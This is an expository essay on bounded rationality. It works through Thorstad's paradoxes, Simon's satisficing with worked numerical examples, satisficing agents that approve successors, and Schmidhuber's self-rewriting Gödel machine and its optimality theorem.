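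A well-known test question shows how a sensible way of thinking might lead to a mistake. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, cites evidence that people who get this wrong often know they might be wrong.

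People may be right not to check every quick answer. Suppose checking an answer takes 1 unit of effort and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake is as bad as losing 10 units. If 5 per cent of a person's quick answers are wrong, leaving them all unchecked loses an average of 0.5 units per answer, while checking them all uses 1 unit per answer. The better policy is to check an answer only when the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. Someone who follows this policy will sometimes get an easy question wrong.

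Researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal if they can choose the penalties for using resources after seeing it. Bales raised the same objection about utility functions. Explicit limits make a claim of optimality easier to test. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models how people learn sequences. Its simulated learner searches for a program that reproduces the sequence it has seen, with limits on its memory, how many candidate programs it can examine and how many earlier choices it can revise.

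Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, adds that the best program for a whole life may not be the best for any one task. A brain that handles conversation, shopping and navigation has to share its resources among them. An excellent overall design might therefore include a poor method for one kind of problem, which makes it harder to show that the design is not excellent.

### Deciding how to decide

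Accounting for the resources used in thinking leads to a regress. If an agent has a problem *P*, it should apparently solve the larger problem *F*(*P*), which takes account of the resources used in thinking about *P*. But thinking about *F*(*P*) also uses resources, so the agent should solve *F*(*F*(*P*)), and so on. According to Das, researchers almost always ignore this regress and assume that *F*(*P*) is a good enough approximation.

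Lipman tries to show that the regress does no harm. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it must do the calculation to know what the bet pays. It could test the number, try an approximate method or guess. It may not know how long a test would take, so it could also look for a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure whether that would be worth the trouble.

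Lipman starts with the set of actions, D₀. He forms D₁ by adding every procedure for resolving the agent's uncertainty about those actions, D₂ by adding every procedure for resolving its uncertainty about the options in D₁, and so on. He is looking for a complete set, in which every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about its options is already one of the options.

Combining all the sets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on is not generally enough. A procedure could start with a computation from the first level, then use one from the second, and continue upwards for as long as it runs. It is not in any of the numbered sets, because it uses computations from all of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using infinite ordinal numbers, which extend counting past the whole numbers. He proves that the sequence eventually stops growing, provided that the agent cannot learn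 about too many aspects of its uncertainty from a single computation. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and deals with finitely many aspects, and the number of steps has a fixed limit. A real computer with a deadline arguably meets these conditions.

An economist would use this sequence to describe the agent's situation, including all its options for further thought. The agent itself does not go through the sequence. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, the economist can only assume that the agent takes whichever option it perceives to be best.

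Lipman's proof that a complete set of options exists answers economists who thought it inconsistent to assume that a limited agent chooses the optimal way to decide. It is much less helpful to someone building an agent, because it does not show how to construct that set and it allows the agent's perceptions to be badly wrong. Lipman's description fits Deep Blue, but it fits equally well an agent that takes the first option it sees because it mistakenly believes all further thought is useless.

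### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad discusses the regress together with another paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Someone looking for a hotel room decides to book the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This can be a sensible way to save time, but the shopper may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. A rational way of deciding seems to have led to an irrational choice. The economist Frank Knight accepted this in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when thinking is not worth the effort.

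One way to avoid the paradox is to call any action rational if it results from a rational way of deciding. Thorstad attributes this view to Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, and notes that Lipman's construction can extend it to the regress. The best option in the complete set would then determine whether everything else the agent does is rational. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. A person may have a good policy about when to check quick answers, but if they answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, the answer is still wrong and the reasoning behind it is still poor.

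Another response is to lower the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad replies that this would allow people to turn down free money. He also argues that satisficing does not end the regress, because an agent still has to choose its threshold and the order in which it considers its options.

His own answer is to judge the choice and the method separately, both by a maximising standard. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility, and using a method to choose a room is rational if no other method has a higher expected utility once the time and effort of thinking are counted. The hotel shopper has therefore made an irrational choice by a rational method. This is not a paradox, because a good method can lead to a bad choice, just as a good bet can lose.

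Thorstad deals with the regress in the same way. An agent faces a series of separate problems, such as what to do and how to decide what to do. People probably face only the first few levels, because they have no control over the higher ones. Each problem can have its own solution, so the agent doesn't need to solve the whole series at once. At the twelfth level, for example, the best option may be not to think at all.

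Thorstad adds that philosophers should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they do. A mother who is struggling to pay for food may have little time to study the terms of a loan, and may borrow more than she can repay. He considers the loan irrational, although she may have divided her attention as well as she could. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that people deserve help unless their own irrational choices caused their troubles.

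Russell and Subramanian judge only the program, so they need not call the loan irrational. This difference would not affect which program a designer should build. Thorstad's account works well for judging decisions, but it does not give a limited agent a way to make them. His standard still requires maximising at every level, and an agent that cannot find its best action may also be unable to find its best method.

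### Finding the best program

Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal, but he points out that it moves the burden of being rational to the designer. This can be an improvement, because the designer may need to search only once. If finding a better route planner delays the van by 1,000 minutes, and the planner saves two minutes a trip, it makes up the delay after 500 trips. But the designer has to decide whether to search before knowing how much time the new planner will save.

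*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes agents that keep programs, data and unfinished computations for later use. Reusing earlier work can let an agent achieve a goal that it could not otherwise achieve with the same amount of work. The value of a search therefore depends partly on what the agent can reuse later.

The mail sorter's designer had an unusually easy search because the programs were all lists of known procedures, each described by two numbers. Russell and Subramanian also considered a designer who has to learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best program by at most ε + 2ε_q. For example, if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. This result holds with high probability, but it still assumes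 that programs are lists of procedures.

Choosing the best program is rarely simple. Das describes an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each one whether it was right. It could use many learning algorithms, and none is clearly best for every kind of data. The designer also has to decide which problems the agent is likely to face, because the best program for one set of problems may do badly on another. If the designer's probabilities for the environments are wrong, a program can be bounded-optimal by the formula and still fail in practice.

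A correct account of what the best program is may still leave open whether anyone can find that program efficiently. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates these two questions in its survey of work on bounded rationality, and places Camara's results among those about what an efficient algorithm can do.

The search is harder still for an agent that must do it itself, because it uses the same time and memory that the agent needs for everything else. In the mail example, the learning took place outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian recognised that a learning agent with too little memory may never settle on one best program. It would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became out of date.

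*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no search program that always finishes can be guaranteed to return a better program whenever one is on offer, if the proposed programs may run for any length of time. Such a search becomes possible if the agent fixes in advance how many proposals it will consider, how long it will spend generating them and how long it will run each one. However, if a program needs slightly longer than the allotted time to produce its answer, that answer is not counted. The agent might also consider a million proposals and still miss almost all the programs that its machine could run.

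Das recommends the more modest standard of using the best known program for the problems the agent is likely to face and testing it on realistic cases. Designers can follow this advice, and most good engineers probably do. But like maximising over the options already examined, it leaves open how long to keep looking.

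## Satisficing, or stopping at good enough

A satisficer keeps looking until it finds an option whose value reaches its threshold, then stops. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed this mainly as a description of how people choose. He thought it might also suggest ways for computers to handle problems far too large to solve exactly.

### Two values in place of many

Simon saw no evidence that people do the computations that maximising requires, or could do them, in situations of any complexity.

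His main simplification was to give each outcome one of only two values, 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The person first picks out some satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an action that can lead only to those. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result, and the person can find it without using probabilities.

This version is stricter than a threshold on expected utility. Suppose the van's program counts any trip with a utility of at least 50 as satisfactory. The country road always gives 55, so it passes. The motorway gives 70 when it is clear but only 10 in a jam, so it fails, although its expected utility of 58 is higher. Simon's rule excludes any option that could turn out unsatisfactory, whereas a satisficer that applied the same threshold to expected utility would accept either road.

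The simplification also reduces the information a chooser has to gather. A chess player can look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then study only Black's replies to it. If Black has an escape, the player tries another move. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, and the method saves work only if a player can recognise enough of the winning positions as won.

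Simon compared satisficing with linear programming, a method for planning under limits such as a fixed workforce or supply of steel. A feasible plan respects the limits, and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. A planner who only wants a pay-off above some amount can add that requirement to the limits and stop at the first feasible plan, without checking whether a better one exists.

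### The house-seller

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, but any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. A scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, seems to leave out this preference.

Simon gave two answers. The first is that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. The second is that money beyond a certain point may matter much less to the seller, in which case a scale with two values fairly approximates the seller's real preferences. The first answer is more useful for a limited agent, which generally examines its options one after another even when they are all available at once.

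If several options are good enough, the agent takes the first one it finds. A chess player who sees a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. An observer can't predict which mate the player will find, because nobody has a theory of the order in which players consider moves. In the house example, the buyers determine the order of the offers, so the rule gives a definite prediction.

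Thresholds can also replace a complete ranking. Someone choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without knowing how much salary would make up for a bad climate. In Simon's account, this person sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. Their preferences violate the completeness axiom, but they can still choose. A committee can use the same method, with each member setting a minimum. In both cases, there may be no acceptable option.

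### A threshold that moves

Simon dealt with that possibility by letting the aspiration level change. It rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when the agent has trouble finding any. For example, a seller who has refused every offer for a month lowers the minimum price until some offer is acceptable, while one who gets five acceptable offers on the first morning raises it to narrow the choice. Simon called this a "vague principle" and left open how to define it formally.

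An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also search more widely. Simon distinguished between all the actions open to an agent and the smaller set it considers. He suggested that the smaller set grows when satisfactory options are scarce and shrinks when they are plentiful. He described agents that mostly widen the search as more persistent than those that mostly lower their aspirations. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns this account into an algorithm for simulated managers, who adjust both their search and their aspirations.

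### Calculating the best threshold

In an appendix, Simon showed how a seller with enough information could set the acceptance price to maximise the expected sale price. Each day, the acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on.

A seller with a deadline can work backwards from it. Suppose one buyer a day makes an offer, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever is offered, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half the offers on day two are higher than this and average $17,500, so a seller who reaches day two can expect 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250. On day one, then, the seller should refuse anything below $16,250. The expected sale price under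 this rule is about $16,950, against $15,000 for a seller who takes the first offer.

Now suppose there is no deadline, but looking has a price. Options arrive one at a time, with values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look costs *c*. An agent with threshold *t* accepts an option with probability 1 − *t*, so it needs 1/(1 − *t*) looks on average. The option it accepts is equally likely to be worth anything between *t* and 1, which averages (1 + *t*)/2. The expected net gain is therefore

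N(*t*) = (1 + *t*)/2 − *c*/(1 − *t*).

As *t* rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1/2 and the cost of looking grows at a rate of *c*/(1 − *t*)². The best threshold is the one at which these rates are equal, so (1 − *t*)² = 2*c*, and

*t* = 1 − √(2*c*).

This holds as long as *c* is no more than 1/2.

Simon's result about acceptance prices leads to the same formula. Suppose an agent has found an option worth *t* and is deciding whether to look once more. The next option will be better with probability 1 − *t*, and the improvement will then average (1 − *t*)/2, so the expected improvement is (1 − *t*)²/2. When this equals *c*, another look brings no net gain on average.

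If each look costs 0.005, the best threshold is 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. The table compares it with some others.

| Threshold | Average looks | Average value accepted | Average cost of looking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first option) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
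| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

An agent that insists on 0.99 does no better than one that takes the first option it sees. Nor does an agent that examines all the options. The best of 100 is worth 0.99 on average, but looking at them all subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.49. With 1,000 options, an agent that looked at every one would end up with about −4. The extra options would barely affect a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9, because it would nearly always have stopped long before reaching them.

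The threshold can also be approximate, since any value between 0.8 and 0.95 leaves the agent at most 0.025 below the best it could do.

### Setting the threshold without the figures

A defender of maximising could argue that this calculation supports their view, since the best threshold is the one that maximises expected net gain. On this view, a satisficer is a maximiser that takes into account the resources that searching uses, much as Good recommended.

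Simon acknowledged that there would be an optimal degree of persistence if an agent could measure both the value of its options and the effort of finding them, but he argued that agents generally lack this information. For example, a seller needs almost complete knowledge of the offers that will arrive on every later day to calculate the best acceptance price, but only has to compare the current offer with a price already in mind to satisfice.

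Simon's ordinary seller therefore starts with a high price and adjusts it up or down in response to offers until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. The search example shows how well this can work. Suppose an agent knows that values run from 0 to 1, but not how they are distributed or how much each look subtracts from its gain. It asks for 0.99 at its first look and lowers its demand by 0.01 after each refusal. If each look subtracts 0.005, the agent takes about 12 looks on average, accepts an option worth about 0.94 and has a net gain of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the best threshold. If it starts one step below 1, it gains 0.78 with steps of 0.001 and 0.80 with steps of 0.1, so it does tolerably well over a hundredfold range of step sizes.

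The agent that lowers its demand by 0.01 at a time would do much worse in a poorer environment. If every option were worth less than 0.5, it would waste its first 50 looks. A simple method of setting the threshold can be good enough, but only if it suits the available options.

### A maze with food in it

Simon took up this dependence on surroundings in a second paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), which models an organism searching for food in a branching maze. According to Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life*, the model showed how a creature could meet many needs at a satisfactory level "without drawing upon superhuman powers of intelligence and computation". Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality.

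Simon also retold the model as a short story, "The Apple". Hugo lives alone in a castle of long, windowless rooms that each take him almost ten minutes to cross. Each room has four or five glass doors at its far end. He can see five or six rooms ahead through them, and they lock behind him. A few rooms contain a table with a meal. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through each door in turn. If he sees a table, he walks to it; otherwise, he goes through one of the doors and looks again.

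A little arithmetic shows why such a crude method keeps him alive. Suppose each room has *d* exits, Hugo can see *v* rooms ahead, no two routes ever meet, and a fraction *p* of the rooms contain food. Each time he enters a new room, *dᵛ* more rooms come into view. The probability that he enters *n* rooms without seeing any food is then

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *dᵛ*).

With four exits per room and a view five rooms ahead, each step brings 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms into view. Even if only one room in 10,000 contains food, Hugo has nearly a 10 per cent chance of seeing some at each step. On average he sees food after about ten rooms, or a little under two hours' walk, which fits the "hour or two" in the story. The chance that he walks through 100 rooms without seeing any is about 1 in 28,000. If he could see only one room ahead, that chance would be 96 per cent.

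The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far Hugo can see. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, also shows that vision and moving in a fairly direct line are important when resources are rare.

Hugo does not need a map, a memory of where he has been or a ranking of meals. In the story he spends about three hours a day looking for food, two eating, and eight to ten asleep, which leaves about ten for wandering and daydreaming. A creature with this much spare time can attend to a second need, such as water, without working out how much food it would give up for a drink.

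One day Hugo finds a table with dark rye bread, imagines the smell of French bread, and walks on until he finds some. Later he develops a taste for ripe olives as well. His aspiration level has risen because food was easy to find, as the 1955 paper suggests it would. He has time for this at first. If half the tables had French bread, insisting on it would roughly double his search to six hours a day. But if he insisted on six delicacies, each of which appeared independently on half the tables, only one table in 64 would satisfy him, and finding a day's meals would take about 190 hours. The simple rule is therefore sufficient only if Hugo's tastes are modest and the castle has plenty of food.

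### Whether people choose this way

The evidence in Simon's two papers is suggestive but thin. He described his 1955 simplifications as based on "casual empiricism" and said he was not trying to establish how often people use them. He did give one problem to a number of students and friends. It included an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the probability of either. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed, and tried to invent others whose results depended less on the uncertain event.

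This fits the idea that people look for new options when none of the present ones is satisfactory, but it fits equally well with a strong dislike of risk, which a maximiser can have too. Simon did not report how many people he asked or how many of them reacted this way. In the 1956 paper he added that psychologists' theories of learning predicted behaviour rather better than economists' theories of rational choice in the few situations where researchers had compared them. These data, which he called scanty, count against the economists' theories, but people could fail to maximise without using a threshold.

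A person's final choice is often poor evidence of the rule behind it. In the three-day house sale, a seller who accepts $17,000 on the first day may have a fixed minimum of $15,000 or may have calculated a minimum of $16,250. A first-day offer of $15,500 would tell them apart, because only the seller with the fixed minimum would accept it. Similarly, with Simon's chess players, someone who sees only the move a player makes cannot tell whether the player stopped at the first good move or compared several. A good test therefore has to control, or at least record, the order in which people meet their options.

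The case for satisficing in an artificial agent depends on what the rule requires the agent to compute, not on how people behave.

### Approving one action at a time

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered satisficing more realistic than maximising for agents with limited resources. To approve an action, a satisficer needs to know only that action's expected utility, while a maximiser also needs to know that no other available action would do better. If there are 2³⁰⁰ plans for loading the van and a satisficer finds an acceptable one on its tenth attempt, it can stop there and justify its choice by that plan's score alone.

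A satisficer can decide using only a lower bound on an option's expected utility. Suppose the van's program has a threshold of 50 and can establish only that the chance of a jam on the motorway is at most 30 per cent. The motorway's expected utility is then at least 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52, so the program can approve it. A maximiser would also have to examine the country road, whose expected utility is 55, and find out whether the chance of a jam on the motorway is below 25 per cent, since only then is the motorway better.

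Satisficing reduces the difficulty of scoring an option but does not remove that difficulty. Calculating a single probability can still be NP-hard, and in some cases the agent may be unable to show that an action reaches the threshold even though it does. A satisficer can then try another action, whereas a maximiser cannot safely ignore the one it failed to score, because that action might be the best.

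### Approving a successor of the same kind

The same advantage helps an agent that is deciding whether to build a successor. Much of the 2013 paper concerns agents that reason by formal proof and pursue a goal G that they either achieve or do not. For the van, G might be that every parcel arrives by six o'clock. The agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to G, and any action with such a proof will do. This is very close to Simon's 1955 rule, in which outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory and the agent looks for an action that can lead only to satisfactory ones.

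Suppose a parent of this kind considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof. The parent can reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
3. So, for every action that the successor might take, if it takes that action, the result is G.
4. The successor will take some action.
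5. So building the successor leads to G.

This conclusion satisfies the parent's rule, so the parent can build the successor. In keeping with the Vingean principle, the parent has not predicted the successor's actions, and the successor may know far more than the parent about traffic, vans and loading.

The second step assumes the parent can trust its successor's proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents the parent from establishing this within the system they share. The fourth step also requires some knowledge of the successor. A program that never finds a proof will sit idle, and the parcels will stay in the depot.

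A similar argument works for expected utility. Let *s* be the successor, *h* a situation it might meet, and *a*(*h*) the action it would choose there. If the successor accepts only actions whose expected utility is at least θ, then

EU(build *s*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *s*) × EU(*a*(*h*) | *h*, *s*) ≥ θ,

because an average of numbers that are all at least θ is itself at least θ. The parent must again assume that the successor will find an acceptable action in each situation and will judge it correctly by the parent's own utilities. Given that, a parent with a threshold of 50 can approve any successor whose threshold is 50 or higher. It does not have to know which situations are likely, because the inequality holds whatever probabilities they have.

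Unlike a maximising parent, the satisficing parent can stop as soon as it has a guarantee that one program will be a good enough successor, though not necessarily the best.

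## Schmidhuber's rule of swapping programs

Unlike satisficing, Schmidhuber's rule doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, because a new program only has to beat the one the agent is already running. Schmidhuber designed a complete machine around this rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write a formal statement that refers to itself. A Gödel machine similarly contains a description of its own program and tries to prove theorems about it.

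### The parts of the machine

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink described the machine as a solver and a searcher that run side by side, with a scheduler that divides the computer's time between them.

The solver deals with the outside world. It can be any program that does something useful, even badly. In the van, it might be a planner that always takes the country road. The searcher looks for improvements to any part of the software, including the solver, the scheduler and the searcher itself.

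To prove that a change is an improvement, the searcher needs premises. Schmidhuber's design stores them in the initial program as axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's memory. One of his examples is that the counter holding the position of the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms specify which inputs count as rewards, and what each computation and each action costs.
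- Environment axioms describe how the world responds to the machine. They can give exact probabilities, such as a 20 per cent chance of a traffic jam, or only a range of possibilities.
- Initial-state axioms describe the contents of memory at the start, including the initial program.
- Utility axioms define the overall goal.
- The standard axioms of arithmetic and probability theory let the searcher combine all of these.

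Schmidhuber points out that a program can include a routine that prints the program's own text. The program can therefore contain a full description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions, each containing the next.

His usual utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ].

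Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the machine's last moment, and E is the expected value. A designer could choose a different goal, such as the best worst-case result or the most reward per hour. Whatever the goal, the utility function accounts for the resources that the proof search uses.

### From candidate to rewrite

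The searcher finds proofs by running short programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's memory, and it builds a proof line by line. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third adds an observation, for example that four particular bits of memory held 1001 at a particular time. This lets the machine use what it has learned from the world. The machine can also run a program to see what it produces, which is sometimes faster than deducing the result. The instructions that write to the proof allow only correct steps, so the machine does not have to check the finished proof for errors.

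The technique also writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory called *switchprog*. One cycle of the machine goes like this:

1. The searcher runs a proof technique for a limited number of steps, and the technique produces a candidate and a proof.
2. An instruction called check() examines the last line of the proof. The search continues unless this line is a target theorem, which states that starting the candidate at some time *t*₁ gives more utility than not starting it.
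3. If the line is a target theorem, check() works out whether there is still time to act before *t*₁. If there is not, the search continues.
4. If there is time, check() changes a single bit of memory, called *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It waits until *t*₁ has passed and then hands control to the candidate.
5. The candidate runs. It can overwrite any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.

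No other instruction can set *switchbit* or start the candidate, so the initial program cannot rewrite itself without a proof. The theorem has to include a time because a useful rewrite may stop being useful later.

There are infinitely many proof techniques, so the searcher needs an order in which to try them. In Schmidhuber's scheme, each technique *w* has a probability P(*w*) that gets smaller as the technique gets longer. With *K* possible instructions, a technique of length ℓ has probability *K*^(−ℓ). In phase *i* of the search, the searcher takes every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*) and runs it for up to 2^*i* × P(*w*) steps. If there are two instructions, a technique of length three has probability 1/8, so it gets up to one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10.

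If a technique needs *f* steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly *f*/P(*w*) steps to find that proof. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in the computer scientist's sense, which ignores constant factors, because 1/P(*w*) stays the same however hard the task is. But this constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique of length 20 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or around 300 years on a computer that performs 10 trillion steps a second. The machine can rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the original searcher must first find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

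### The target theorem

In symbols, the target theorem is

u[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > u[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)].

*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1) is the machine's state at time *t*₁ with *switchbit* set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The whole formula means that the machine can expect more utility over the rest of its life if it starts the candidate at *t*₁ than if it does not.

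If *switchbit* stays at 0, the present program and its searcher keep running. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrites the searcher would find later.

Suppose the van's present program would be worth 10 over the rest of its life if it never changed again. A candidate program is worth 12, but it deletes the searcher to make room for more maps. If the present program keeps searching, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding a program that brings its total to 20, and otherwise it earns 10. Continued search is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.

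Schmidhuber's rule compares the candidate's 12 with 15, so it does not swap. A rule that compared the candidate with the frozen program's 10 would swap.

Suppose another candidate makes the same improvement but keeps the searcher. It has the same 50 per cent chance of reaching 20, and it earns 12 if the search fails, so it is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16. Schmidhuber's rule accepts this candidate. The machine can therefore make a small improvement now without giving up the chance of a bigger one, as long as the rewrite does not damage its ability to search.

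The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating any of these numbers. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes part of the searcher twice as fast. If the rewrite takes up almost none of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing the exact utility of either choice.

He also imagines a machine whose solver starts with a very long preparation, in a world where the best action is to press a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever.

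### The global optimality theorem

An agent that accepts the first improvement it finds might get stuck at a local optimum and miss a much better option. Schmidhuber argues that his machine avoids this problem. According to his global optimality theorem, if the machine has proved a target theorem about a candidate, then starting that candidate has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that the machine's formal language can express, and it assumes that the axioms do not lead to a contradiction.

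The proof is short:

1. At time *t*₁ the machine can either start the candidate or keep searching.
2. The value of searching takes into account every other candidate that the searcher might produce later, even if there are infinitely many.
3. If it were better to wait for one of those candidates, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.
4. The machine did prove it, so starting the candidate is better than waiting.

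In his Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber makes the same point less formally: before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that it is not useful to keep looking for alternatives.

Step 3 needs the axioms to be true as well as consistent. If the van's axioms give the chance of a jam as 5 per cent when it is really 50 per cent, the machine might correctly deduce that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem is therefore only as reliable as the designer's description of the hardware and the world.

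Schmidhuber also uses "globally optimal" in a limited sense, meaning that the chosen rewrite is the best relative to the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs. In the van example, the machine would accept the candidate worth 16 even if there were a program worth 30 that the searcher would never find, and the theorem would still hold. Bounded optimality is a stricter standard because it compares a program with every other program that the machine could run.

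### The relaxed version

Schmidhuber also offers a weaker target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥". The machine can then rewrite itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. A similar optimality theorem holds, except that starting the candidate is now at least as good as waiting.

Every rewrite that passes the original test also passes the relaxed one, as do some that fail the original. In the van example, a candidate worth exactly 15 would pass the relaxed test. So would a rewrite that only renamed a variable, if making the change used no resources.

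He illustrates the relaxed version with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it will go hungry if it doesn't leave soon. It should be able to prove that leaving now is a good idea, and it can rewrite just that part of its plan. It can leave the details of the route and tomorrow's plans for later.

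Schmidhuber concludes that a small rewrite is often easier to justify than a complete one. The van example suggests one reason. When a rewrite leaves the searcher unchanged, the two futures have much in common, so the proof can deal mainly with their differences.

### Improving the improver

If a machine uses a searcher to improve its solver, we can ask what improves the searcher, what improves that in turn, and so on. Lipman dealt with a similar regress by describing ever larger sets of options. Schmidhuber instead says that his machine combines all these levels into one.

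Earlier general-purpose methods, such as Leonid Levin's universal search and two methods devised by Marcus Hutter, rely on a fixed procedure for finding good programs. They are optimal if one ignores constant factors, but Schmidhuber puts those factors at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because the procedure is fixed, these methods can never reduce their own constants, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite itself to do so if it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile.

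The single level works because utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so both sides of the target theorem include the effects of all later rewrites. Suppose a candidate makes the van 5 per cent faster but introduces a fault that will later make the searcher accept a disastrous rewrite. The disaster lowers the left-hand side of the inequality, so the machine should not be able to prove that the candidate is better.

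*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) answers readers who worried that the theorem protects only the first rewrite. The machine makes that rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful when all the rewrites that follow from it are taken into account. This condition is demanding because the machine has to prove something about choices that its successor has not made yet. Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

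The same reasoning applies when the machine changes its own goal. Schmidhuber points out that the machine judges a new utility function by its present one, so it cannot switch to a new one merely because that one would give huge rewards. It can change its axioms only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. For example, it might turn a theorem it has already proved into a new axiom, which would make later proofs shorter.

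The machine might also stop improving itself. If the best policy in its world is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, it could delete its searcher to save time. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) notes that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the searcher.

A machine that will run for 100 years might spend the first ten building a faster computer. If it received no reward during those ten years, it would then need more than 100/90, or about 1.11, times its original yearly reward to end with a higher total. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the machine should start building only if it can prove that doing so will increase its total reward.

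### When the machine cannot find a proof

Sometimes the searcher cannot prove whether a candidate is better or worse than continuing. In that case *switchbit* stays at 0 and the present program keeps running, just as it would if the searcher had proved the candidate worse.

This caution can make the machine miss a good rewrite. Suppose the candidate is still worth 12 and the frozen program 10, but the searcher is very unlikely to find anything else, so continued search is worth only 10.5. Swapping would gain 1.5, but to prove this the machine has to show that its searcher is unlikely to find something better, which may be very hard. The machine might therefore be unable to swap even if it can easily prove that the candidate is worth more than the frozen program.

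A rule that compared the candidate with the frozen program would do better in this case but worse in the original example, where it would give up 15 for 12. If the machine cannot prove that the candidate is better than even the frozen program, neither rule allows the swap. The machine may find a proof later, but by then it will have lost some of the benefit.

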